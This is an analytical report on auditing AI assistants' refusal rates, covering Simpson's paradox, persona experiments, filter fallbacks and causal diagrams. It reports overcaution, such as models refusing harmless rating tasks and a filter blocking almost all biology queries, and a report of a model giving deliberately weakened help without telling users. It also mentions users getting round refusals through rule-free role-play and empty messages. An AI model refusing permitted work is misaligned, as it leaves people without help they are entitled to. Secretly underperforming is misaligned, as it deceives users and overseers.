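A rate per request gives more weight to users who send more requests. An auditor can give every user equal weight by averaging the users' individual refusal rates. The two methods can rank assistants differently, even in a randomised trial with a constant split.

Suppose that a trial assigns 500 general users and 500 specialists to A, and the same numbers to B. General users send ten requests each. Specialists find A more useful, so they send 20 requests each to A but only five to B. With the same refusal rates as before, the results are:

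| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per request | 2,100 of 15,000 (14.0%) | 775 of 7,500 (10.3%) |
| Average of users' own rates | 11% | 14% |

A refuses both groups less often but has the higher refusal rate per request, because specialists, who are refused more often, make up a larger share of its requests. The random assignment equalised the mix of users but not the mix of requests. Averaging by user gives the right order here, but it may not with logs from two companies, because their shares of specialists may differ whether the auditor counts users or requests.

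A third measure, the share of users who get at least one refusal, depends on how much people use the assistant. If an assistant refuses 2% of requests at random, about 18% of people who send ten requests will get at least one refusal, compared with 87% of those who send 100. An assistant whose users send more requests would therefore look worse on this measure than another with the same refusal rate.

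OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations show how much a rate can depend on whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures describe what users wrote, not how well the assistant replied, but a rate of harmful replies would also depend on which unit was counted.

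*Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) reports a reversal of this kind in a real recommender system, which chooses what to show people online. The paper examines whether relevant items from two groups of providers get equally prominent positions. One established measure compares the items within each "user", here meaning a single recommendation event, and another pools the items across all users. In the paper's introductory example, orange items rank below blue ones for every user, but orange items have the better average position overall (4.3 against 4.7, where 1 is the top). This happens because blue items are more often relevant to casual users, for whom the system places all relevant items lower down.

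In the real system, one group of providers had less exposure than the other in the pooled data, but more after Prost and colleagues reweighted the data so that both groups had users with similar characteristics. They published no absolute figures because the data were sensitive, and the corrected result depends on which characteristics they chose to match. In 160 simulations, where they knew the true gap within users, the pooled gap was off by 4.0 percentage points on average and the reweighted estimate by 0.9. In an audit of refusals, the two assistants would take the place of the provider groups. The study is evidence that a difference in users can reverse a comparison in a working product, but not that this has happened with refusals.

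### Harm to one group

An overall rate can also hide harm to one group when an audit covers only one assistant. Specialists send 5% of B's requests, and its pooled refusal rate is 4.1%. If an update cut refusals for general users from 3% to 2% but raised them for specialists from 25% to 40%, the pooled rate would fall to 3.9%, and the company could truthfully report an improvement.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a similar pattern after training models to be fairer on one attribute. Overall scores showed no loss of fairness on other attributes, but separate results for each context showed significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous contexts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can match a country's overall figures while being wrong about every subgroup, because the errors cancel. It recommends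 publishing the result for the worst-served group beside the overall score.

The table compares the designs when an auditor publishes only pooled rates.

| Design | Reversal | Crossover | Hidden harm to one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt set for all assistants | No, unless prompts drop out or repeat unequally | Yes | Yes |
| Same prompts with stated identities | No, with the same exception | Yes | Yes |
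| Each assistant's own logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One set of logs replayed through all models | No, with the same exception | Yes | Yes, including people who had stopped using the old model |
| Complaints and volunteer reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially groups that seldom report |
| Randomised trial, constant split | Only by chance or through unequal use | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised trial, changing split | Yes, unless the analyst weights by period | Yes | Yes |

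## Do refusal rates and user populations differ enough for a reversal to happen?

In the invented example of assistants A and B, both refused specialists far more often than everyone else, and specialists sent 40% of A's requests but only 5% of B's. Whether real assistants resemble this example depends on how unequally they treat their user groups and how unevenly those groups are split between products. Most of the evidence on unequal treatment comes from experiments with invented users. Surveys show roughly who uses which assistant.

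### Experiments that change who is asking

Outside researchers can rarely see which real users get refusals, so they write different identities into the prompt, keep the request the same and compare the refusal rates. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, did this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They sent it more than 225,000 requests, each after a short biography giving the user's age, gender, ethnicity, political views or favourite American football team. GPT-3.5 refused requests for prohibited information more often when the biography described a young, female or Asian American user.

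The gaps were widest for politics. When a request leaned right, GPT-3.5 refused conservative users 44% of the time and liberal users 76% of the time. When it leaned left, the rates were 68% and 40%. If each group sent equal numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning requests, the overall refusal rates would be 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, so averaging would remove nearly all of the difference.

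These results are now mostly of historical interest. The design made large gaps likely because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some, but not all, of 22 test personas. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, and the researchers warn that they do not represent real members of the groups. Even two sets of biographies for the same ethnicity could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for prohibited information.

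Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tried to separate the effect of identity from other causes. They asked 16 open models to take on one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, and then do one of three harmless tasks: decide whether one sentence followed from another, rate how polite a text was, or rate how offensive it was. They worded the instructions in nine ways, which made 135 combinations of persona and wording. Testing every text with all 135 would have taken too long, so they drew ten at random for each text. Each model received about 127,000 prompts.

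On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic tasks, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. The models differed far more than the tasks did. On offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of prompts and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Across the two rating tasks, average refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied persona to 14.7% for a Black persona. The White persona had the second-highest rate, 12.3%, which suggests that the models reacted to any mention of race, not only to mentions of minorities. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier research had probably overestimated the effect of personas.

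People seldom state their race before asking a question, but their writing may reveal it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two signals. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 prompts drawn from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, he gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard American English.

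Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the user who said he was Black than the one who said he was White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse the Singaporean. When dialect, rather than a biography, indicated who the user was, the gap between Black and White users shrank to 0.6 points and refusals became much rarer in every group. The researchers wrote the dialect versions with help from a language model and caution that real speakers may write differently.

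Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit labels. However, only 38 of the 1,743 replies they counted as refusals were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma may have treated an unfinished sentence as an unfinished request, although that wouldn't explain why it did so more often for the Black user.

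Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, in *Behavioral Coherence*, had six models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma while playing 627 different women. Only Llama-3.1-8B refused repeatedly. It made three attempts per persona, and refused at least once for 107 of the 627 and all three times for 17. It refused more often when the persona was aged 15 to 18, had not finished high school or was very religious. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same series, completed the questionnaire for all 627, and so did GPT-5.4.

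At the other extreme, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found no refusals when eight kinds of user asked GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B for career advice. They sent only 30 prompts per identity to each model, so they could have missed a refusal rate of several per cent for one group. However, they did find that GPT-4 hedged more when it advised younger men.

### Task and model explain most of the disagreement

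| Study | What the prompt asked for | Which models refused | Difference between identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Political arguments, prohibited information | GPT-3.5 (the only one tested) | Up to 32 points |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Logic, politeness and offensiveness ratings | Mainly Llama 2 and 3, Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma 2 | About 10 points, averaged over models |
| Haq and Saldías | Sentences on gender, race, religion and politics | Gemma-3-12B, but not Qwen | 7.5 points, Black against White |
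| Sharma and colleagues | A questionnaire on abortion stigma | Llama-3.1-8B, out of six | More refusals for teenage, less educated and very religious personas |
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | Career advice | Neither of two | None |

The same model can look fair or unfair depending on the task. In tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, Llama3-8B refused 0.06% of the logic tasks and 23% of the offensiveness ratings, with the same 15 personas for both. An identity can probably cause a refusal only when the model is already close to refusing the request, which is not the case with ordinary career advice.

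The choice of model matters at least as much. Within the Llama family, refusals to rate offensiveness fell from 87% for Llama2-13B to 0.1% for the later Llama3.2-3B. Within Google's Gemma family, they rose from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13% for Gemma2-9B. Models also differed in which personas they refused most. Older Llama models refused Black and White personas most often, while Qwen1.5-32B refused non-binary and transgender ones most often. Two models like these could easily form a crossover, where each model has the higher refusal rate for a different group.

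Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of a refusal. In the study by Haq and Saldías, the user who said he was White received the most outright refusals (15), while the one who said he was Black received the most evasions (630). Similarly, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave minors the fewest replies with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", because it tended to change the subject instead. An auditor who searched for those phrases would have concluded that GPT-3.5 refused minors least often.

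The experiments also differ in whose identity they describe. Li et al., Haq et al. and Amiri-Margavi et al. described the user. Plaza-del-Arco et al. and Sharma et al. assigned the identity to the model as a role, and a model may refuse to play a Black woman for reasons unrelated to how it treats Black women who use it. None of the five studies measured refusals to real users.

### Different groups ask for different things

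All of these experiments hold the request constant. This isolates the effect of identity but leaves out differences in what groups ask for, which are probably the larger source of unequal refusal rates in real use. If a change of task can raise a model's refusal rate from 0.06% to 23%, a group that brings more of the sensitive tasks will get more refusals even from an assistant that ignores identity.

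Al Hasan and Biswas measured an effect of this kind in more than 7.1 million replies, although their groups are those mentioned in the prompts, not groups of users. Their adjustment for the mix of toxic and benign prompts uses this formula:

adjusted refusal rate for group C = Σ P(refusal | C, t) × P(t)

Here t is the type of prompt, benign or toxic, and the sum runs over both types. P(refusal | C, t) is the share of prompts of that type about group C that the model refuses, and P(t) is that type's share of the whole benchmark. The toxicity-adjusted refusal gap, written Δ, is the observed rate minus the adjusted one. With only two types of prompt, it simplifies to:

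Δ = (toxic share of C's prompts − toxic share of all prompts) × (C's refusal rate on toxic prompts − C's refusal rate on benign prompts)

Suppose that 60% of the prompts about a group are toxic, compared with 50% in the benchmark, and that a model refuses 30% of the toxic prompts and 8% of the benign ones. The observed refusal rate is 21.2% and the adjusted rate is 19.0%, so Δ is 2.2 points. This is close to the largest gap that Al Hasan and Biswas report, 2.16 points for the European model Teuken. The largest gap for Llama-3-8B was 1.16 points.

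A shift of 2.16 points from the mix of prompts can be far larger than the difference between current assistants from the leading companies. In Anthropic's tests on benign prompts with the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were 0.13 points apart. The shift would be small compared with the widest gaps between models, since some refuse 40% of benign prompts and others almost none.

Adjusting for toxicity doesn't remove every difference either. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall.

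Different groups of users ask chatbots for different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. One in five adults under 30 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49 and a smaller share of older people. Women were slightly more likely than men to do this, and men were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for work. Younger adults also asked for medical advice more often. An assistant that handles emotional or medical questions cautiously would therefore affect some age groups more than others, even if it had no information about users' ages.

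The evidence on language is thinner. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B answered multiple-choice questions after reading a short biography of the user. The models withheld information more often when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a home outside the United States. Those users still wrote in English, as did everyone in the persona experiments. Anthropic's single over-refusal figure for seven languages doesn't show whether a request in Hindi is refused more often than the same request in English.

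Companies create other differences on purpose. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users under 18. It also offers selected life-science institutions a less restricted version of its services, so vetted scientists can get fewer refusals than other scientists. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

### Claude Fable 5 and the biologists

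The best-documented difference by occupation comes from Anthropic. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it explained that it had intentionally blocked "almost all biology queries" at launch. It feared that the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon, and a very broad filter let it release the model to everyone else while it worked on a more precise one.

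The two statements fit together only if few sessions involved biology. If nearly every session with a biology question triggered the filters, such sessions can't have made up much more than 5% of the total. They probably made up less, since cybersecurity requests triggered the filters too. A biologist would have triggered the filters almost constantly, while most other users seldom would have. None of the experiments with stated identities found a gap that large.

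In Anthropic's apps, however, blocked requests fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them. The company called this a far better experience than an outright refusal. That was probably true for someone with a question about a blood test, but a researcher who needed Fable 5's greater ability in molecular design did not get it.

The 5% figure is therefore not a refusal rate. The share of requests that got no answer depended on the user's settings and on whether the request came through an app or the API. According to Anthropic's help page, a user who turns off automatic switching gets a paused conversation instead of an answer from Opus. Opus also has its own safeguards, which can block the request a second time.

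Fallback can also distort the apparent user mix. After a conversation switches to Opus, it stays there unless the user changes back. A biologist's follow-up questions may then count as requests to Opus, which would make biologists look rarer among Fable's users than they are.

At launch, Anthropic's restrictions were invisible to users who wanted help with AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give them deliberately weakened help without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who counted refusals and fallback notices would have missed these cases. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that trigger a visible fallback.

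On 7 August, Anthropic announced the update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had consulted experts, rewritten the rules for what the filter should allow and retrained the filter. The company expected students, health professionals and people with everyday health questions to benefit most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

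The average improvement is a poor guide to what researchers experienced. Suppose this restricted work had caused 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks before the update. If all 10 were among the 15 that remained afterwards, researchers' share of the fallbacks would have risen from 10% to 67%, and a virologist might have noticed no change.

Some researchers can get looser safeguards. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a few vetted researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters. It later introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, with more permissive safeguards on several of its models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page directs life scientists who need advanced capabilities to that programme. The company recommends against other biologists using Fable models professionally. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of expanded support for scientists that biology and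 chemistry researchers would be limited to its Opus-class models for now.

This advice could itself produce a reversal between Fable and Opus. Suppose Fable blocks 1% of ordinary requests and 90% of biologists' requests, while Opus blocks 0.5% and 10%. If biologists follow the advice, they might send only 0.5% of Fable's requests but 20% of Opus's. Fable would then block 1.4% of all its requests and Opus 2.4%, even though Opus blocks both groups less often. With these invented figures, Opus has the higher overall rate whenever biologists send more than about 10% of its requests.

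### Who uses which assistant

The best public figures on who uses each assistant are by age in the United States. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of adults who ever use each of seven chatbots. Claude is used by 10% of adults under 30, 9% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 1% of those 65 or over. For Microsoft's Copilot, the shares in the same age groups are 17%, 22%, 19% and 10%.

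These figures show how popular each assistant is within an age group. Calculating each group's share of an assistant's users also requires the sizes of the groups. According to the U.S. Census Bureau (2025), people aged 65 or over made up 18.0% of the population in 2024 and children 21.5%, so the older group was about 23% of adults. Bowling Green State University's *Demographic Variation by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024* reports that people aged 50 to 64 were another 18% of the population, also about 23% of adults. The remaining 54% of adults were aged 18 to 49.

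Pew's survey helps to divide this last group by age. Chatbot use was 66% among adults under 30, 61% among those aged 30 to 49, and 63% for the two combined, which implies that two-fifths of adults under 50 were under 30. The same calculation with ChatGPT use gives one-third. A value between the two puts about 20% of all adults in the under-30 group and 34% in the 30-to-49 group.

Multiplying each age group's share of the adult population by the percentage of that group who use Claude gives the percentage of all adults who are in that group and use Claude. The four results add up to 6.2%. Adults aged 65 or over account for 0.23 percentage points of that, so they make up about 4% of Claude's users. The table shows the same calculation for four chatbots.

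| Age | Share of US adults | Claude users | Copilot users | ChatGPT users | Character.ai users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 32% | 19% | 28% | 49% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 49% | 43% | 43% | 35% |
| 50–64 | 23% | 15% | 25% | 19% | 8% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 4% | 13% | 10% | 8% |

People aged 50 or over make up about 38% of Copilot's users and 19% of Claude's. Character.ai, where users talk to invented characters, has the youngest users, nearly half of them under 30.

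These are rough estimates. The 1% of older adults who use Claude corresponds to about 13 of the survey's 1,290 respondents in that age group, and rounding alone could put older adults' share of Claude's users anywhere from 2% to 5%. The estimated group sizes affect the division at age 30 but hardly affect the one at 50.

The gender mix of users also differs between assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 22% of men and 13% of women use Copilot, while ChatGPT is equally popular with both. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, about 63% of Copilot's users are men, compared with half of ChatGPT's. Gemini, Grok and Claude also have more male than female users. Overall chatbot use is much higher among Asian adults (70%) than among White adults (46%), and higher in upper-income families (66%) than in lower-income ones (41%), but these totals don't show whether these racial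 and income groups choose different assistants.

All of these figures count people who ever use a chatbot, while a pooled refusal rate counts requests. A third of adults under 50 use chatbots every day, and older adults are less likely to, so younger people probably account for a larger share of requests than of users. The survey leaves out people under 18, for whom OpenAI has separate rules. It also covers only one country and doesn't break down use of individual chatbots by occupation or language, so it can't show how many biologists or security engineers each assistant serves.

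### No published reversal so far

Nobody appears to have published a reversal between two deployed assistants across user groups. This is only weak evidence that reversals don't happen, because an auditor would need refusal rates for the same user groups from two companies, and each group's share of the requests, to find one. The persona experiments measured refusal rates only for invented users of bare models, and Pew reports age shares but no refusal rates.

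The available numbers are still enough to estimate how much two user mixes would have to differ for the ranking to reverse. An assistant with the lower refusal rate in every group has the higher pooled rate when its extra share of users from the group refused more often, multiplied by the gap between the groups' refusal rates, is larger than its advantage within the groups. The table assumes that one assistant refuses both groups one percentage point less often than the other, so the gap between groups is the same for both assistants.

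| Groups compared | Gap in refusal rates | Difference in mix that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative users of GPT-3.5, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning requests | 2 points | 50 points |
| Users who say they are Black or White, Gemma-3-12B | 7.5 points | 13 points |
| People who want offensiveness ratings or logic tasks, average of 16 models | 13.3 points | 7.5 points |
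| Biology sessions and all others, Fable 5 at launch, counting fallbacks | 90 points (assumed) | 1.1 points |

The share of users aged 50 or over differs by about 19 points between Copilot and Claude. With that difference, refusal rates for older and younger adults would have to differ by about five points to cancel a one-point difference in overall refusal rates. That seems implausible for everyday requests, since Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each refused less than 0.5% of benign prompts in Anthropic's claude.ai tests. Those two models' rates differed by only 0.13 points, which an age gap of about 0.7 points would offset if their shares of older users also differed by 19 points. But when the average rate is below 0.5%, a 0.7-point gap means refusing one age group several times as often as the other, and no study has found this for adults of different ages making ordinary requests.

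Differences in what people ask for leave more room for a reversal. Llama-3.1-8B refused less often than Gemma2-9B on both the logic task (0.04% against 0.05%) and the offensiveness ratings (6.1% against 13.2%). If content moderators, who need offensiveness ratings, sent 10% of the requests to an assistant built on the Gemma model, and the other 90% were logic tasks, its pooled refusal rate would be 1.4%. An assistant built on the Llama model would have a higher pooled rate if moderators sent more than about 22% of its requests. That 12-point difference in the moderators' share is smaller than the age difference between Copilot's and Claude's users, and it could easily be larger for a company that sells to social media platforms.

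A reversal requires the smallest difference in user mix when one occupation faces special filters. If an assistant blocks nearly everything that one profession asks, one or two extra requests per hundred from that profession can cancel a one-point advantage among all other users. On the present evidence, it is possible but unlikely that differences in adult users' age or gender would reverse the ranking for ordinary benign requests. It is quite plausible that differences in the share of biologists or security engineers would, particularly if an auditor counts fallbacks as refusals.

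## Which groups should be separated, and when does separating them mislead?

In the example of assistants A and B, the rates for each user group were the right ones to compare, and the pooled rates misled, only because people were specialists or general users before they chose an assistant. You can't tell that from the numbers. If the rows were labeled differently, the pooled rates could be the right ones to compare, even with the same numbers.

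### One table, two right answers

Suppose a company randomly assigns 20,000 people, half to assistant A and half to assistant B. Everyone starts with a general question, and the auditor looks only at each person's last request. A gives fuller first answers, so 40% of its users go on to ask something technical, compared with 5% of B's.

| Last request | A: refusals | B: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 285 of 9,500 (3%) |
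| Technical | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
| All | 920 of 10,000 (9.2%) | 410 of 10,000 (4.1%) |

These are the figures from the earlier table with new labels. Random assignment made the two sets of people alike at the start, so the pooled rates now show that getting A instead of B raises the chance of a refusal on the last request from 4.1% to 9.2%. The rows no longer compare similar people, because people who ask B a technical question despite its thin first answer are probably more determined than most. The higher refusal rate doesn't make A the worse product, though, because its users got 3,200 technical answers and B's got 375.

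*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) makes the same argument with a medical example and a farming one. In the medical example, 40 of 80 patients get a treatment. Of those, 50% recover, against 40% of the untreated, yet the untreated recovery rate is ten percentage points higher among men and also among women. The treatment looks better overall because most of the treated patients are men, who recover more often anyway. A new patient should therefore go without the treatment, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex. The farming example uses the same numbers, but replaces the treatment with a white plant variety, the control with a black one, recovery with high yield, and sex with height. The white variety yields more overall but less among tall plants and less among short ones, and here the farmer should plant the white variety.

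Their explanation uses exchangeability. Units such as patients are exchangeable for some outcome if your joint probabilities for their outcomes stay the same however you shuffle the units. A prediction about a new unit should be based on past units that are exchangeable with it. For a new male patient, those are the men who had the same treatment. An unplanted seed has no height yet, so the farmer can only compare it with all the earlier seeds of its variety.

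Pearl thinks both judgements rest on causal knowledge, namely that the variety affects how tall a plant grows and that a treatment doesn't affect a patient's sex. Lindley and Novick considered explaining the judgements in causal terms but decided against it because causation did not seem "to be well defined". Pearl points out that different causal arrangements can produce exactly the same data, so no statistical test on the table can distinguish them, however large the sample. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, also treats the choice between combined and separate tables as a causal question that statistical criteria can't settle.

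### Traits that users bring with them

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. For profession, the diagram has three arrows:

profession → choice of assistant
profession → refusal
choice of assistant → refusal

Profession is a *confounder* here because it affects both which assistant people use and how likely their requests are to be refused. For example, a hospital might buy assistant A for its toxicologists. Separating users by profession removes this influence from the comparison.

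Pearl's *back-door criterion* states the general rule. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two things, whichever way the arrows point. A grouping is suitable for measuring the effect of the assistant on refusals if it meets two conditions:

1. The assistant does not affect which group a person is in.
2. The grouping blocks every path between assistant and refusal that contains an arrow pointing into the assistant.

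The path from assistant back to profession and on to refusal has such an arrow, and separating by profession blocks it. When both conditions hold, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this formula for the effect, with g standing for a group:

P(refusal | do(A)) = Σ P(refusal | A, g) × P(g)

The term do(A) means giving everybody A, rather than observing the people who chose it. P(g) is the group's share of the whole population. In the original example, specialists sent 4,500 of the two assistants' 20,000 requests, or 22.5%. The formula gives a refusal rate of 6.05% if everybody used A and 7.95% if everybody used B, assuming people would ask either assistant the same things.

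A user's age and first language are also settled before they open an assistant, so both are natural candidates for separate reporting. The case for separating users by access tier is less clear, because the company decides who gets each tier.

### Things the assistant changes

In the version of the table with random assignment, the diagram is different:

assistant → later topic → refusal
assistant → refusal

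The later topic is a *mediator*, a step between the cause and its effect. Holding it fixed removes part of the effect the auditor wants to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with birth control pills. The pill promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots. A researcher who compares only women who are not pregnant misses this protection and can't tell whether the pill raises or lowers a woman's overall risk of clots.

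Conversation length is a mediator for the same reason. If one assistant's answers lead users to ask more follow-up questions, its conversations become longer and give it more chances to refuse. An auditor who compares only ten-message conversations misses this effect. The auditor also compares different kinds of users, since users need more patience to reach ten messages with an unhelpful assistant. An engineer may still want to know whether A's filter is stricter on technical questions as such. The safest way to find out is to send the same technical questions to both assistants.

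Groups defined by the company itself need particular care, because moving people between groups can change every group's rate. Average verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell among students at every level of school grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to more generous grading, which moved the best students at each level into the next one up, where they were weaker than average.

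The same could happen with users whom a company flags as high-risk. Suppose that 1,000 users each send the same number of requests, and an assistant refuses 1% of requests from 800 of them, 10% from another 100 and 40% from the last 100. If the company flags only the last 100, the refusal rate is 2% for unflagged users and 40% for flagged ones. If it then flags the middle 100 as well, the rates fall to 1% and 25%. Both groups seem to get better service, although nobody gets fewer refusals and the pooled rate is still 5.8%. To compare refusal rates before and after the change, an auditor would have to use the same definition of the flagged group for both.

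### Selecting on a common effect

Separating groups can also create a difference where none exists. Pearl gives the example of two coins tossed independently. If you keep only the tosses in which at least one coin landed tails, the coins become related, because whether you keep a toss is a common effect of both. When the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but when the first shows tails, the second shows tails only half the time.

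This also explains Simpson's pack of cards, in which colour and face were related only after the cards were sorted into dirty and clean. Pearl cites Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), who say that dirt was a common effect of a card's colour and face, while sex in the medical story was a common cause of treatment and survival. The back-door criterion therefore supports Simpson's choices, which were the combined table for the cards and separate tables by sex for the medical story.

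An auditor who collects conversations that users have posted online can make the same mistake. Suppose two assistants, A and B, each receive 10,000 requests and refuse 5% of them. Users of each assistant post 20% of the conversations that end in a refusal. A's users post 1% of the conversations that end in an answer, while B's users post 10% because B has a prominent share button.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
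| All requests | 500 refusals in 10,000 (5%) | 500 refusals in 10,000 (5%) |
| Posted conversations | 100 refusals in 195 (51%) | 100 refusals in 1,050 (9.5%) |

The diagram is assistant → posting ← refusal. A looks five times as likely to refuse, although the two assistants behave identically.

It would be convenient if an auditor could safely separate users by anything that came before their first request. Pearl shows that this isn't always so. Suppose that large employers give their staff A and small employers give theirs B. Half of the staff at each kind of employer do hazardous work. Both assistants refuse 20% of requests from people in hazardous work and 2% of requests from everybody else, so each has a pooled rate of 11%, and the pooled comparison is correct. Large employers send all their staff on a safety course, while small ones send only those in hazardous work:

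employer → choice of assistant
employer → safety course ← hazardous work → refusal

If the auditor looks only at people who took the course, A's rate is still 11%, but B's is 20%, because every B user who took the course does hazardous work. Splitting by the course alone therefore makes A look better than it is, even though the course took place before anyone used an assistant and neither assistant affected who took it. Splitting by the type of work would have been fine.

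### When refusals change who is asking

Refusals can change the user mix. Some people stop after a refusal and others try again, and both reactions change the logs an auditor uses to calculate the next refusal rate.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the first reaction. A simple comparison would be misleading because people who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations whatever the reply. Kireyev therefore used a natural experiment. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. For example, one request for a television episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused it nine times and answered it once.

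The data came from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and covered 15 models. Four models appeared in two samples, making 19 model-sample combinations. Kireyev kept the prompts with at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, had a language model label whether the first reply was a refusal, and recorded whether the user sent another message. The main estimate adjusts for the prompt's content and risk score. It uses one statistical model to predict the chance of a refusal and others to predict the chance that the user continues.

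Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued. The drop ranged from 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points and was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The adjustment changed the results a great deal for some models. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance. The effect also depended on the users. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts.

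Kireyev measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they left the service. Many users were enthusiasts and testers, all the prompts were in English, and the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the exact losses probably don't carry over to today's assistants. The study is still good evidence that refusals can affect some users more than others and so change who keeps writing.

If some users who are refused leave for good, an assistant's pooled refusal rate can fall without any change to the assistant. Suppose an assistant starts with 1,000 specialists and 9,000 general users, who each send one request a month. It refuses 30% of the specialists' requests and 2% of the general users' requests, and half of the people who get a refusal never return. The pooled rate is 4.8% in the first month. By the twelfth month, about 167 specialists and 8,060 general users remain, and the rate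 is 2.6%.

If the remaining specialists ask the same kinds of things as those who left, separate rates for specialists and general users would show that nothing had improved. But specialists with the most sensitive work are the most likely to be refused and leave, so those who remain may ask less sensitive questions, and their refusal rate would then fall too. To avoid this, an auditor would need to settle on a list of users early and find out what happened to those who left.

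Retries usually raise the logged refusal rate. Among the non-empty messages that users sent after a refusal, Kireyev found that 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get round the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a character without rules. Suppose that 100 people make one request each and a filter blocks ten of the requests, however they are worded. If those ten people give up, the refusal rate is 10%. If each tries twice more, the log contains 30 refusals in 120 messages, or 25%. Two identical assistants could therefore have very different logged rates because one has more persistent users.

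Some retries succeed, so a logged refusal doesn't always mean the user got no answer. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. Users in this sample seemed 8.2 points more likely to continue after a refusal, the only large positive estimate among the 13, although the margin of error included a decrease. Kireyev attributes this result to persistent users, not to the model.

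An auditor can avoid much of the distortion from retries by counting only the first request in each conversation, as Kireyev did. But the mix of first requests can still change over time. One fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of the risky prompts it received in November 2023 and 25.4% of those it received in March 2024. Once the prompt was known, the date barely improved predictions of refusal, so the most likely explanation is that people were asking for different things.

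### Request type: two fair questions

Request type is the hardest factor to place in a causal diagram. A user may choose an assistant because of the questions she has, which makes request type a confounder. She may also drop a subject after two refusals, which makes her later requests a mediator. An auditor ranking two assistants can partly separate these roles by using only what people wanted before the first reply, such as their stated purpose at sign-up.

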